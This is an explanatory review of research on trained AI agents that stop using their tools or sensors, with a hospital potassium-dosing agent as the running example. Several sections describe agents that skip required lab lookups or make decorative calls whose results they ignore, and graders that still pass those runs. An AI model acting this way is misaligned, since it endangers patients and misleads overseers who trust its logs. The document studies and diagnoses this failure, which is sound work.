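# Detecting when a trained agent stops using its intended tools or sensors

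## What does it mean for an agent to stop using a tool or a sensor?

An AI agent repeatedly observes and acts, and its behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which developers connect to outside functions such as a search engine, a database, a code interpreter, or a routine that crops and enlarges part of an image. Robots also have cameras and joint sensors. A trained agent has stopped using a tool or sensor when its answers or actions no longer depend on that tool or sensor's output, even though the connection still works.

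An agent can stop using a tool or sensor without its score falling, which makes the change easy to miss. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an image-reading agent further, and the share of attempts in which it zoomed in fell from about 20% to about 2% while its accuracy rose. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. It may be harmless when the agent is answering quiz questions about photographs. But if an agent proposes a drug dose without checking the patient's laboratory result, a correct dose is partly luck, and the next patient may have a result that calls for a different dose.

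### A hospital agent

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital record system with 100 patient profiles and 300 physician-written tasks. In one kind of task, the agent must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order 10 mEq (milliequivalents, the usual dosing unit) of replacement potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L below 3.5. A patient at 3.2 should get 30 mEq, and a patient at 2.8 should get 70. The agent has nine functions, including one that searches laboratory results and one that creates a medication order.

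Suppose a hospital trains an agent for this job. The agent gets the potassium value through a *tool call*, a request to an outside function that leaves an entry in a log. It also has a camera pointed at the bedside monitor, and the picture enters the model's input at every step. The camera is a *sensor channel*, which delivers readings without a request. The *policy* is the learned rule that gives the next action based on everything observed so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the doctor's instruction to the final order. An *outcome reward* is a training score that depends only on whether the final result is right.

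Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained a similar agent in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*. It answers questions about real, de-identified hospital records using a retrieval tool and a Python interpreter. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the same question several times and makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt scored 1 if a second model judged the answer correct and the format was right, and 0 otherwise. The share of correct answers rose from about 20% to about 77%. The prompt instructed the agent to trace every claim to printed output or a computation, but the reward did not check whether it did. Under any outcome reward, two attempts that end in the same correct answer receive the same reward, whether or not the agent opened the record.

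### Four ways to act without the evidence

In the simplest case, the agent never calls the tool. A clinical agent's log, for example, might show the doctor's instruction and then the order, with no laboratory search in between. Anyone who reads the log can see the omission, but an automatic grader may not check for it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct MedAgentBench runs and deleted the required laboratory lookup from the copies, leaving the order unchanged. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 altered copies. Since Ghafouri created these omissions, the result doesn't measure how often agents skip the lookup themselves. To estimate that, she also examined 587 unaltered runs that the grader had passed, and 9 of them (1.5%) lacked the lookup. In those nine, the agent correctly placed no order, but it had never fetched the value needed to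 justify leaving the patient untreated.

A malformed call, in which the agent tries to use the tool but the request breaks the tool's rules, is harder to recognise. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists the usual forms, including a missing parameter, a value of the wrong type and a tool that is not on the agent's list. The log often shows an error message, but Knorr and colleagues warn that one badly formed search parameter can return an empty result with no error. An empty result does not look suspicious in their setting, because the right answer to 110 of their 424 validation questions is that no matching record exists.

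A broken call can also be missing from the log, because the software around a model records only the calls it can find in the model's output. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the label "omitted tool call" to any text from which none of its parsers could extract a call. The label covers refusals and, presumably, calls too garbled to parse. Someone has to read the raw output to tell the two apart.

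Training can produce garbled calls. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* that reinforcement learning inflated the probability that a small language model would produce the special markers that open a tool call and close a turn. Stray markers first appeared in ordinary replies, and later the output shrank to little more than markers. Performance dropped abruptly to near zero, so in this case at least the problem was visible in the score. Hao and colleagues argue that the model could still use tools, since it performed relatively well when they tested it in a different format. An engineer who only counted valid calls could easily conclude that the agent had abandoned its tools.

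In a *decorative call*, the agent uses the tool, but the result doesn't affect what it does. For example, it searches for the potassium value, receives it, and orders the dose it would have ordered anyway, so the log looks normal. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a street-food picture. Before answering, it wrote and ran Python code that only reloaded and displayed the original picture, without cropping or enlarging anything. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try. Reading the code is enough here to see that the call could not have helped.

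The hospital case is harder to detect because the agent runs the right search and gets back a relevant value. Suppose the agent habitually orders 30 mEq. If the result is 2.8, that order conflicts with the recorded value, and a checker that knows the dosing rule will catch it. Ghafouri's test included 60 such conflicts between the order and the laboratory result, and the benchmark's grader caught all of them. But the usual 30 mEq is correct when the result is 3.2, and the log is then identical to that of an agent that read the result and calculated the dose. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the record shows what information was available and what the agent did, but that neither establishes what the model relied on.

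Disuse is even harder to detect with a camera, because images arrive at every step whether or not they influence the policy. The share of steps with an image therefore stays at 100%. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, studied robot policies that receive camera images together with readings of the gripper's position and opening. They found that vision played only a limited role when the robot had to locate its target, which is when it needs vision most. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a robot policy with its image input removed still succeeded between 82% and 96% of the time on three groups of simulated tasks, but only 31.8% of the time on the group with long tasks. A policy can also ignore instructions given in words. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced one robot model's instruction with a blank, the model's performance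 on one group of tasks hardly changed.

The robots' success without an image shows that the image was unnecessary for those tasks, but it does not show that the image had no effect on the robots' movements. The policies that Lu and colleagues studied learned by imitation, that is, by copying recorded demonstrations, and they may never have made much use of the camera. An agent has stopped using a tool or sensor only if an earlier version depended on it, and establishing that requires a comparison over time.

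### Counting calls and testing reliance

Two measures of tool use are common. The *tool-use rate* is the share of rollouts that contain at least one tool call. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) defines it as *q* = Pr(tool use | *x*), the probability that the current policy uses a tool when given task *x*, and reports values of roughly 20–35% during GRPO training. *Calls per task* is the total number of calls divided by the number of rollouts. The same number of calls per task can correspond to different tool-use rates. If 1,000 rollouts contain 1,900 calls, there are 1.9 calls per task, but the calls might come from 950 rollouts with two calls each (a rate of 95%) or from 190 rollouts with ten calls each (a rate of 19%).

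*Reliance* is the degree to which the agent's output changes when someone removes or alters a tool result or a sensor reading. Measuring it requires intervening in this way, because reliance depends on what the agent would have done with other information, and counting can't determine that.

These numbers can be far apart. Suppose the hospital agent attempts the potassium task 1,000 times and searches the laboratory results in 950 of those rollouts, so its tool-use rate is 95%. If 900 of the test patients have a potassium level of 3.2 and the agent orders 30 mEq for nearly everyone, it scores about 90%.

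Now an evaluator replays the 950 rollouts that contain a search. Each replay runs up to the point where the result comes back, and there the evaluator substitutes a value that calls for a different dose, for instance 2.8 in place of 3.2. An agent that relied on the result would change nearly all of its orders. This one changes 10. Reliance, measured as the share of orders that change, is 10/950, or about 1%, and since language models usually pick their words with some randomness, a few of those ten changes may be chance. Neither the rate nor the score would have warned anyone, yet a real patient at 2.8 would get less than half the dose they need. (Real tests need more care over which results to alter and how to compare the outputs.)

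A count also leaves out what each call was about. Lin and colleagues use the example of an agent that must refund a duplicate charge. If the agent looks up the amount of one charge and refunds another, it has made a call but has not established anything about the charge it refunded, even if the two amounts match. A potassium search on the wrong patient's record would raise the hospital agent's tool-use rate just as much as a search on the right one.

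### When fewer calls are acceptable

Some tool calls are unnecessary. If the doctor's message already contains a potassium result from ten minutes ago, searching for it again may only add delay. *ToolGate* (2026) tested image-reading agents by forcing an answer immediately before and immediately after each tool call. Most calls left the answer unchanged, and calls corrected wrong answers about as often as they spoiled right ones. A filter that blocked calls in advance cut the average number of calls per task from 2.73 to 1.02, mainly by removing calls that would have changed nothing. Guo and colleagues found similar redundancy in two image agents. Of the problems each agent solved with tools, 93% for one and 96% for the other could also be solved in at least one of two setups without tools.

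A fall in the tool-use rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a fault, because the agent may have learned to skip calls that never helped. That explanation depends on whether the agent could have had the information some other way. Training can plausibly teach a model to read small details in a picture without zooming in, or to do sums without a calculator, but it cannot teach the model the potassium level of a patient admitted this morning. If the rate falls on tasks where the needed fact exists only in the database, it is hard to argue that the skipped calls were unnecessary. A hospital's procedures may also require the lookup, in which case skipping it is a violation even when the dose is right.

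The reverse mistake is to assume from a steady rate that the agent still depends on the result. In the invented example, the rate could have been 95% both before and after the agent stopped depending on the result.

### A change in the model or in the software around it

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary software around the model, often called a harness or orchestrator, assembles the prompt, describes the available tools, finds tool calls in the model's output, passes them on and limits the number of turns. A change to any of these steps can change the number of tool calls in a log even when the weights stay the same.

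In MedAgentBench, Google's Gemini models tended to wrap their tool calls in code-block markers, so Jiang and colleagues had their orchestrator strip the markers before parsing. Without that step, the benchmark could have counted the same requests as invalid calls. A hospital could accidentally create this problem by renaming its laboratory search function and leaving the old name in the prompt.

Lin and colleagues ran five models under two harnesses each, one associated with the model's family and one common to all five. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 63.0% of cases correctly under its own harness and 57.5% under the common one. GLM-5.2 did better under the common harness, with 41.0% compared with 37.7% under its own. These scores measure whole tasks rather than tool use alone, but they show that not every change in an agent's behaviour comes from its weights.

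A developer who has kept the earlier version can, in principle, easily tell the two causes apart by running the old weights under the current software on the same tasks. If the old model still makes its calls and uses the results, the new weights are the more likely cause. If it fails in the same way as the new model, the software is the first place to look.

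## Which trained agents have stopped calling their tools?

The best evidence comes from training runs in which researchers kept the surrounding software fixed and counted tool calls as the weights changed. In several of these runs, the agent called its tool less and less while its answers improved. In others, the agent's score fell along with its ability to make valid calls, which needs a different fix.

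### An image agent that stopped zooming

Kim and colleagues started from Mini-o3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had already trained it to inspect pictures by zooming. To zoom, the agent writes the coordinates of a rectangle and specifies whether to cut it from the original picture or from an earlier crop. The software adds the new crop to the conversation, and the agent can then zoom again or answer.

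The researchers trained this agent further on 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional layout of photographed scenes, such as which of two objects a man is facing. Many of the questions concern objects that are small or unclear in the full picture, so zooming could plausibly help. They used GRPO with changes from DAPO, a variant that makes training more stable. One change weakens GRPO's preference for short outputs. Another excludes attempts that exceed the turn limit, which a simpler method would count as failures. These changes gave the agent some protection against being penalized merely for taking a long time to look.

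The agent's zooming nevertheless fell from about 20% of attempts to about 2% by step 80, while its accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test with 5,250 multiple-choice questions, rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. Kim and colleagues use the term *tool-use collapse* for a fall in the tool-use rate to near zero during training.

Even 20% was low for an agent that its developers had trained to zoom. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* that Mini-o3 averaged 5.5 calls per question during training. Mini-o3 specialises in visual search, where the target is usually tiny, whereas the objects in 3DSRBench vary widely in size. So some of the decline presumably happened when Kim and colleagues changed the questions, before they changed any weights.

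The higher score also did not carry over to CV-Bench-3D, a related test with 1,200 questions about depth and distance. Accuracy there fell from 77.6% to 76.7%, a difference of about 11 questions that may be noise. The result gives no sign that the agent had become better at spatial reasoning in general.

Kim and colleagues repeated the training on 6,000 questions from another spatial dataset, SAT, to check whether the small training set had caused the drop in zooming. This time the agent used the zoom tool in about 40% of attempts at the start of training, but the rate again fell to near zero. The rate does depend on the reward. A bonus for zooming raised it to 100% in a parallel run, while a bonus for varied output left it at about 3%.

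The agent scored higher while hardly zooming, so the researchers tested whether it had ever needed the tool. They trained another copy that could not zoom during training or in the final test. It reached 58.1%, 1.1 points below the agent that was free to zoom but had mostly stopped. The researchers conclude that early zooming worked as scaffolding, exposing the model to useful details during training, and that the model kept what it had learned from them after it stopped zooming.

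A gap of 1.1 points is small for the conclusion drawn from it. The unrestricted agent still used its zoom in about 2% of attempts, and those zooms could explain the whole gap if slightly more than half of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. That seems unlikely, but Kim and colleagues don't report testing the finished agent with its zoom switched off, which would have settled the question. They also report no repeated training runs, so some of the gap may be chance.

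### Charts and medical images

*OPENTHINKIMG* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a similar decline in tool use, in an agent that answers questions about charts, and described it as a success. The model, Qwen2-VL-2B, is much smaller than Mini-o3. It can call tools that read printed text, mark a point, draw a line across the chart or enlarge one panel. It first learned from 1,471 worked examples of tool use, mixed with as many that reason in text alone. It was then trained with GRPO on 14,501 questions, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

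The agent made about 0.63 tool calls per question at the start of GRPO training and between 0.10 and 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps. Its accuracy on 1,000 test questions rose from 45.67% before this stage to 59.39% after it. Its written output grew from about 66 tokens (words or word fragments) to about 85. Su and colleagues infer that the agent had become efficient, calling a tool mainly when the call was likely to help.

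That may be right, but call counts and overall accuracy cannot confirm it. An efficient agent drops only its useless calls, whereas one that has lost the habit of calling tools drops useful calls too, and could still score 59% if it has also become better at reading charts unaided. Telling them apart would require sorting the questions by whether a tool call changes the answer, then checking where the agent still makes calls. Su and colleagues describe two questions that the trained agent answered correctly with tools and GPT-4.1 got wrong without them. These selected examples show that some useful calls remained, but not how many were lost.

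Su and colleagues also trained a version that did not receive the tools' visual output, and it reached 51.63%. This resembles the result of Kim and colleagues' zoom ban, because in both cases access to the tool during training seems to help an agent that ends up seldom using it. The surviving calls might again explain part of the difference. At 0.12 calls per question, at most 12% of questions can involve a call, so about two thirds of those questions would have to change from wrong to right to account for all 7.76 points. (This is a rough bound, since the call count comes from training questions and the accuracy from test questions.)

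Kim and colleagues tested an agent on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, using the OpenThinkIMG tools, which let it read text, detect and outline objects, locate points and draw axes. Under ordinary training, its tool-use rate fell throughout the run. Its final accuracy was 46.34%, but the researchers give no accuracy from before training for comparison. They also plot the tool-use rate without stating figures, so the experiment shows that tool use fell but not precisely by how much. The result suggests that the decline is not limited to zooming or to spatial questions.

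In all of these runs, the tool gave the model a better view of a picture it already had. The hospital agent can only learn potassium levels by searching for them, so these runs are weak evidence about whether it would stop searching.

### Training that left tool use low, and training that raised it

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Mini-o3 was also trained from, with tools to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images. In one run, the reward depended only on correct answers and formatting. The agent often guessed from the untouched image, and occasionally zoomed once without materially changing its answer. Dong and colleagues describe it as almost never calling tools, although their count stays near one call per question. When they added a bonus for correct answers that came with a tool call, the agent called tools somewhat more, but often after it had already given its answer.

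Nobody had trained the agent in the first of these runs to depend on its tools, so it failed to adopt them rather than abandoning them. Its score on scanned documents, most of which the researchers had rotated or flipped, still rose from 50.2% to 62.6%.

Rewarding only correct answers does not always reduce tool use. In another run, the same team first trained the model for 200 steps to use the tools accurately. They rewarded it when its crop covered the right region, when it turned a page the right way up, or when its lines and points landed near the correct coordinates. They then trained it for 200 steps with the same questions, prompts and answer-based reward as in the run where the agent mostly guessed. This time the agent made three to five calls per question, and Dong and colleagues report that tool use typically increased as training went on.

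The extra calls seem to have helped most where the image was hard to read. On the rotated documents, the agent with tool practice scored 77.3% and the agent without it scored 62.6%. On infographics shrunk to a low resolution, the scores were 71.0% and 60.2%. On questions about tables, both agents scored about 70%. However, the gain on rotated infographics was only 1.4 points, and the agent with tool practice also had twice as many training steps.

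Practice beforehand cannot be the whole explanation, because Mini-o3 had also practised zooming and stopped within 80 steps. The choice of questions probably matters. Dong and colleagues trained on sideways documents and high-resolution scenes, where an agent that never used its tools would often fail. A copy of Mini-o3 without a zoom tool did nearly as well as the original on spatial questions, so Mini-o3 had little to gain from zooming on them. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

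Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, report another case in which an agent kept using a tool after training on final answers. Their agent plays Countdown, a game of combining three or four given numbers to reach a target, and can call a calculator. It solved 35.8% of 1,024 new problems on the first attempt after supervised practice with the calculator, and 66.0% after reinforcement learning with DAPO. Access to the calculator helped. In a comparison with equal training budgets and a different algorithm, agents solved 56.6% with it and 50.6% without it. Xu and Wang conclude that the training encouraged more effective tool use. Calls could become more effective without becoming more frequent, so this is weaker evidence that tool use increased than the counts from Dong and colleagues.

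The table compares the image agents. Some researchers report the share of attempts with at least one call and others report calls per question, so you can compare rates within a row but not always between rows.

| Study | Task | Model | Tool | Starting rate | Final rate | Change in accuracy or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Spatial questions | Mini-o3 | Zoom | About 20% of attempts | About 2% | 54.5% to 59.2% |
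| Kim and colleagues | Spatial questions (SAT) | Mini-o3 | Zoom | About 40% of attempts | Near zero | Small gain, no figure stated |
| Kim and colleagues | Radiology questions | OpenThinkIMG agent | Text reading, detection, outlining, points, axes | No figure stated | Lower, no figure stated | Final accuracy 46.34%, no starting figure |
| Su and colleagues | Chart questions | Qwen2-VL-2B | Text reading, points, lines, enlargement | 0.63 calls per question | 0.10–0.12 | 45.67% to 59.39% |
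| Dong and colleagues, answer reward only | Documents, scenes and charts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zoom, rotate, flip, draw | Near one call per question | Near one | 50.2% to 62.6% on rotated documents |
| Dong and colleagues, tool practice first | Documents, scenes and charts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zoom, rotate, flip, draw | No figure stated | 3–5 calls per question | 50.2% to 77.3% on rotated documents, over both stages |

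### When tool use breaks down

Xu and Wang also tried GRPO in place of DAPO, and the reward and the use of the calculator collapsed together after about 30 steps. They blame GRPO's handling of groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Such a group offers little to compare, and GRPO divides by the small spread of its rewards, which makes the updates noisy. DAPO discards groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and in Xu and Wang's run these made up 60.7% of the total. This collapse might look much like Mini-o3's decline on a chart of tool calls alone, but the score distinguishes the two.

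Hao and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent makes a series of tool calls over several turns of conversation, for example to book a flight and then post about it. An attempt earned a reward of 1 only if the agent got the entire interaction right. After GRPO training, the Qwen2.5 model's average score fell from 3.5% to zero, and the Qwen3 model's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%. The researchers traced the breakdown to the special markers that open a tool call and close a turn.

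To track the breakdown, Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into healthy tool calls, healthy responses (ordinary replies without tool markers), *polluted* outputs with stray markers, and *collapsed* outputs that contained little but markers. The same sorting could help an engineer whose agent has started making fewer calls. A quiet decline like Mini-o3's would presumably appear as a growing share of healthy responses. If polluted outputs are increasing instead, a breakdown may be coming.

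A fall from 3.5% to zero is hard to interpret because the model could barely do the tasks to begin with. ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, gives a clearer comparison. When Hao and colleagues kept the call format from training, the original Qwen2.5 model averaged 31.6% and the GRPO-trained version scored zero. When they switched to ACEBench's own format, the trained version scored 24.75%, close to the original's 26.0%. These scores support the argument that the trained model could still use tools, but only for simpler tasks, since both versions scored zero on multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's format.

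Training on correct examples before starting reinforcement learning brought the Qwen2.5 model to 17.25%, but the Qwen3 model still ended at zero. Hao and colleagues suspect a formatting mismatch, because the Qwen3 prompts contained an empty reasoning section during reinforcement learning that the supervised examples had lacked. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked better. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate correct solutions to the tasks it had failed on every attempt. In one version, they also trained it on critiques of its attempts written by another model. The best averages were 25.75% for Qwen2.5, with the critiques, and 23.25% for Qwen3, without them.

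This repair made the Qwen2.5 model worse at calling tools in ACEBench's unfamiliar format. The model scored 12.0% after alternating training with critiques and 8.75% without them, less than half its score before any training. If a hospital later changed the call format in its harness, its repaired agent could be worse at calling tools than the untrained model.

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a slower breakdown in agents that answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The researchers trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with three and seven billion parameters, and all four models collapsed within 300 steps of GRPO. They propose that the cause is *lazy likelihood displacement*, in which the probability of correct attempts stays flat or falls during training when it should rise.

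To measure it, take a correct attempt with actions *y*₀ to *y*ₜ, such as search queries and a final answer, and add up the change in the log-probability of each action:

Δ = Σ [ln π_new(*y* | context) − ln π_old(*y* | context)]

Here π_old and π_new are the policy before and after training, and the context is everything the agent has received and written before that action. Δ should be clearly positive. Displacement occurs when Δ is at or below a threshold that is small, zero or negative. For example, if an update cuts the probability of a correct search query from 0.5 to 0.4 and changes nothing else, Δ is ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22.

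A correct attempt can become less probable even though it is rewarded, because right and wrong attempts often begin the same way. For example, an agent might find the correct article and then misread it. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, so the penalty for the wrong answer also falls on the good search before it. By about step 140, roughly 60% of wrong attempts opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt had. Deng and colleagues show mathematically that the penalties can outweigh the credit when the model assigns the wrong attempts a low probability and its internal representations of right and wrong attempts are similar. Each loss of probability then makes the next one more likely, which they call a death spiral.

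The early stages look like success. In the run that Deng and colleagues describe in most detail, rewards rose at first while the probability of correct responses hardly moved. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability slowly declined while rewards kept rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the weight updates became enormous, and training collapsed. The share of valid searches and the length of responses stayed nearly constant before the collapse, so monitoring the tool-use rate would have given no warning, even though the probability of correct responses was already falling.

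The remedy is an additional penalty on updates that make a good action less probable. It applies only to attempts that scored at or above their group's average, and only when an action's total log-probability falls. The penalty is the sum of max(0, ln π_old − ln π_new) over the action's tokens, so only tokens that became less probable add to it. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty delayed collapse from about step 200 to about step 220, and with a weight of 0.2, training remained stable. The average score on seven sets of questions rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the larger base model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the larger instruction-following one. The lower scores are from ordinary GRPO's best version before the collapse, so the comparison, if anything, favors ordinary GRPO.

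The smaller base model also had a less obvious problem. Under ordinary GRPO, it settled into making a single search. The penalty raised its average score from 31.2% to 36.0%. Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty's protection of the final answer to discourage the model from answering too early, and the average rose to 44.0%. Most of this improvement came from questions that require facts from several documents, where the score rose from 24.0% to 37.2%. On simpler questions, it rose only from 52.0% to 53.0%.

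## Why does training for right answers drive tool use down?

Under an outcome reward, training makes tool calls more common only if attempts that use the tool reach the right answer more often than attempts that don't. If direct answers are right even slightly more often, tool calls become rarer, even if the tool is very useful on some questions.

### The basic pressure

Suppose an agent calls its tool with probability p. It answers correctly with probability q_t when it calls the tool and q_f when it does not. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the expected reward is

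J = p·q_t + (1 − p)·q_f

A language model turns internal scores into probabilities, so training moves p by moving its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and each increase in p changes J by q_t − q_f times as much. Multiplying the two gives

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(q_t − q_f)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent calls its tool with probability p = 0.2 and succeeds with probability q_t = 0.55 when it calls the tool and q_f = 0.58 when it answers directly. The gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.03), or −0.0048, so training lowers the log-odds of calling. The tool may still be working well, since direct answers succeed only three percentage points more often. As p falls, the gradient gets smaller but stays negative unless q_t or q_f changes, so p has no natural stopping point above zero.

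The formula treats every question alike, so it hides the questions where the tool helps most. Suppose the tool raises accuracy from 10% to 90% on one question in twenty and lowers it by 7.4 points on the rest. The average effect is again about −3 points. If the agent can tell the two kinds of question apart, it may learn to call the tool only on the first kind; otherwise, it will call the tool less on both.

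The gap between q_t and q_f also changes during training, because the agent gets better at answering directly. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image models with a zoom tool and tested each at 21 points during training, with and without the tool. By their measure, over 70% of the total change in performance also appeared without the tool. In Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already trained it to zoom, accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it, so the tool's advantage shrank. In Qwen2.5-VL, which had no such prior training, the advantage grew. Training for right answers therefore does not always weaken an agent's reason to use a tool, but it may do so gradually when the agent starts out good at using it.

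### Why a lost habit is slow to return

GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same question, so it can't learn whether a tool helps from a question where no attempt uses it. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) and *R²* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) both sampled eight attempts per question. If each attempt independently uses the tool with probability p, the chance that none of the eight does is (1 − p)⁸. That is about 17% at p = 0.2 and about 85% at p = 0.02.

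When no attempt in a group calls the tool, the group provides no evidence about whether a call would have helped. Training on that group can still improve the agent's direct answers, which raises q_f and makes the tool look worse by comparison. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proposes a correction that compares the average reward of attempts with a call to that of attempts without one. The correction is zero whenever a group lacks either kind.

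Now suppose the agent meets a question that it can answer only with the tool. If all eight attempts in a group are direct, they all fail and earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the group. At p = 0.02, this happens about 85% of the time on the questions that could restore the habit of using the tool. The agent can still recover through the few groups in which one attempt calls the tool and succeeds while seven direct attempts fail. The successful attempt's reward is about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, so GRPO's scaling gives it a large push.

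These percentages assume that the agent uses tools at the same rate on every question. If the rate varies from question to question but has the same average, even more groups will contain no tool call, although the calls that remain may be concentrated on questions where they help.

An agent that starts with a strong habit of calling tools should therefore be less likely to stop, and some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to solve competition mathematics problems with a code tool. One agent went straight into reinforcement learning and drifted towards minimal tool use. Another first learned from worked solutions that mostly contained one or two tool calls, and its tool use rose at first and then dropped to a low level. A third first learned from solutions with many more calls and kept using the tool heavily throughout. They use the term *interaction collapse* for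 the failure in which an agent reasons at length in text and then runs a trivial check in code.

They also found that starting from about 4,000 solutions with at least nine tool calls each led to higher final accuracy than starting from 22,000 solutions with at most one. They attribute this to the call-heavy examples keeping the agent's behaviour more varied during training. This is compatible with the group calculation, since only varied groups allow a comparison.

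Zhao and colleagues saw something similar by accident. Their method, which discourages redundant zooming, reduced Qwen3-VL's calls from 1.17 per question to 0.99. When they applied it to a different model, calls fell from 0.52 per question to zero. They suspect the low starting rate was the cause, but the two models differ in other ways too.

### Longer attempts and turn limits

An attempt with a tool call usually takes more turns and more text than a direct answer. The original GRPO averages the update over the length of each attempt, so each token in a long correct attempt gets less credit than a token in a short one. Kim and colleagues suspected that training favours the shorter, tool-free route. However, they had already switched to DAPO's averaging, which weights all tokens equally, and their agent still stopped zooming. They conclude that GRPO's length bias alone does not explain the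 collapse. Su and colleagues' chart agent supports this conclusion, because its written answers grew longer while its tool calls declined.

However, weighting every token equally can create a different length effect. Longer attempts have more tokens, so they have more total influence on the update. If they tend to be wrong, their penalties count for more. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* measures this in Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model trained on mathematics with a tool. Compared with weighting every attempt equally, weighting by length turned the total credit on tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of training batches. Kim and colleagues may therefore have replaced one length effect with another, but this is a conjecture because the measurement comes from a different model and task.

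The same paper derives when tool calls receive net blame. In the version of GRPO it studies, credit and blame in a group balance across the agent's turns, but not necessarily across the text of its tool calls. Suppose four right and four wrong attempts each have three turns, and each token receives +1 in a right attempt and −1 in a wrong one. If the right attempts contain 20 tokens of tool calls per turn and the wrong ones 30, the calls receive 240 in credit and 360 in blame. In general, tool calls receive net blame exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones, which can happen even if most attempts are right.

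In the run, though, the share of attempts that included a tool call stayed broadly stable. The share of calls that executed successfully fell, and accuracy eventually fell too. So there is good evidence that the mechanism makes tool calls worse, but not yet that it makes an agent stop using its tool.

Turn limits could reduce tool use further if an attempt that runs out of turns counts as a failure, because that lowers q_t. Kim and colleagues' agent stopped zooming even without that penalty, so a collapse doesn't require it. The limit does affect what an agent learns. Zhang and colleagues trained one agent with a maximum of 10 calls per attempt and another with a maximum of 50. When they later allowed 256 calls, the second agent scored 83.0% and the first 77.7%, but the first did better when the test limit was tight. The comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that a low limit makes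 agents abandon a tool altogether.

### Failed calls

A failed call uses up a turn and returns no evidence, so frequent failures also lower q_t. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, agents were more likely to call the tool again after a failure than after a success, and in all four models tested, retries were more common in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. When the final answer is wrong, GRPO penalises a successful retry as much as the failed call before it.

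The paper's remedy raises the credit on tool calls just enough to keep the total from being negative, and adds two other changes. Together, the three changes improved the three-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.61 points. This makes it more plausible that the negative credit was harmful, although the combined gain does not isolate the effect of raising it.

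Error messages that don't explain the fault presumably make matters worse, since the agent can't correct its next call, but these experiments don't establish that. The malformed calls that Hao and colleagues traced to stray markers are a separate problem.

### Questions that don't need the tool, and penalties on calls

If most training questions are answerable without the tool, q_t and q_f will be close together, and small disadvantages of using the tool can decide whether training raises or lowers tool use. There is plenty of evidence that such questions are common. Guo and colleagues' two image agents could solve most of the problems they solved with tools without them as well. Choosing harder pictures may not be enough to change this. About 80% of Ma and colleagues' training set consisted mainly of high-resolution questions meant to encourage zooming, and most of the improvement still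 appeared without the tool. A direct test would train copies of one agent on mixtures with different shares of tool-dependent questions.

Zhao and colleagues estimated that share for seven image benchmarks. They ran Qwen3-VL on every question five times with a zoom tool and five times without. A question counted as *tool-beneficial* if the model was right at least four times with the tool and at most twice without it, and called the tool in at least three of the five tool runs. These questions made up at most 12.44% of any benchmark. On three benchmarks, more than 60% of questions were *tool-independent*, meaning the model was right at least four times out of five both with and without the tool. The labels depend partly on the model. With Mini-o3 as the tool user, the highest tool-beneficial share was 15.40%.

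Their training method then tries to remove only the useless calls. Among correct attempts at the same question, it favours those with a lower cost. The cost includes an estimate of how many calls were redundant, plus a charge of 0.5 for each call on a tool-independent question. To judge a call, the researchers replace the returned crop with random crops from the same picture and compute how probable the agent's next piece of reasoning would have been:

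d = (average log-probability with the real crop) − (average log-probability with random crops)

If d is low, the real crop made little difference to what the agent wrote next, and the method treats the call as redundant. When checked against necessity labels from another model, the score ranked a necessary call above a redundant one about 77% of the time on one benchmark and 64% on another, compared with 50% for guessing.

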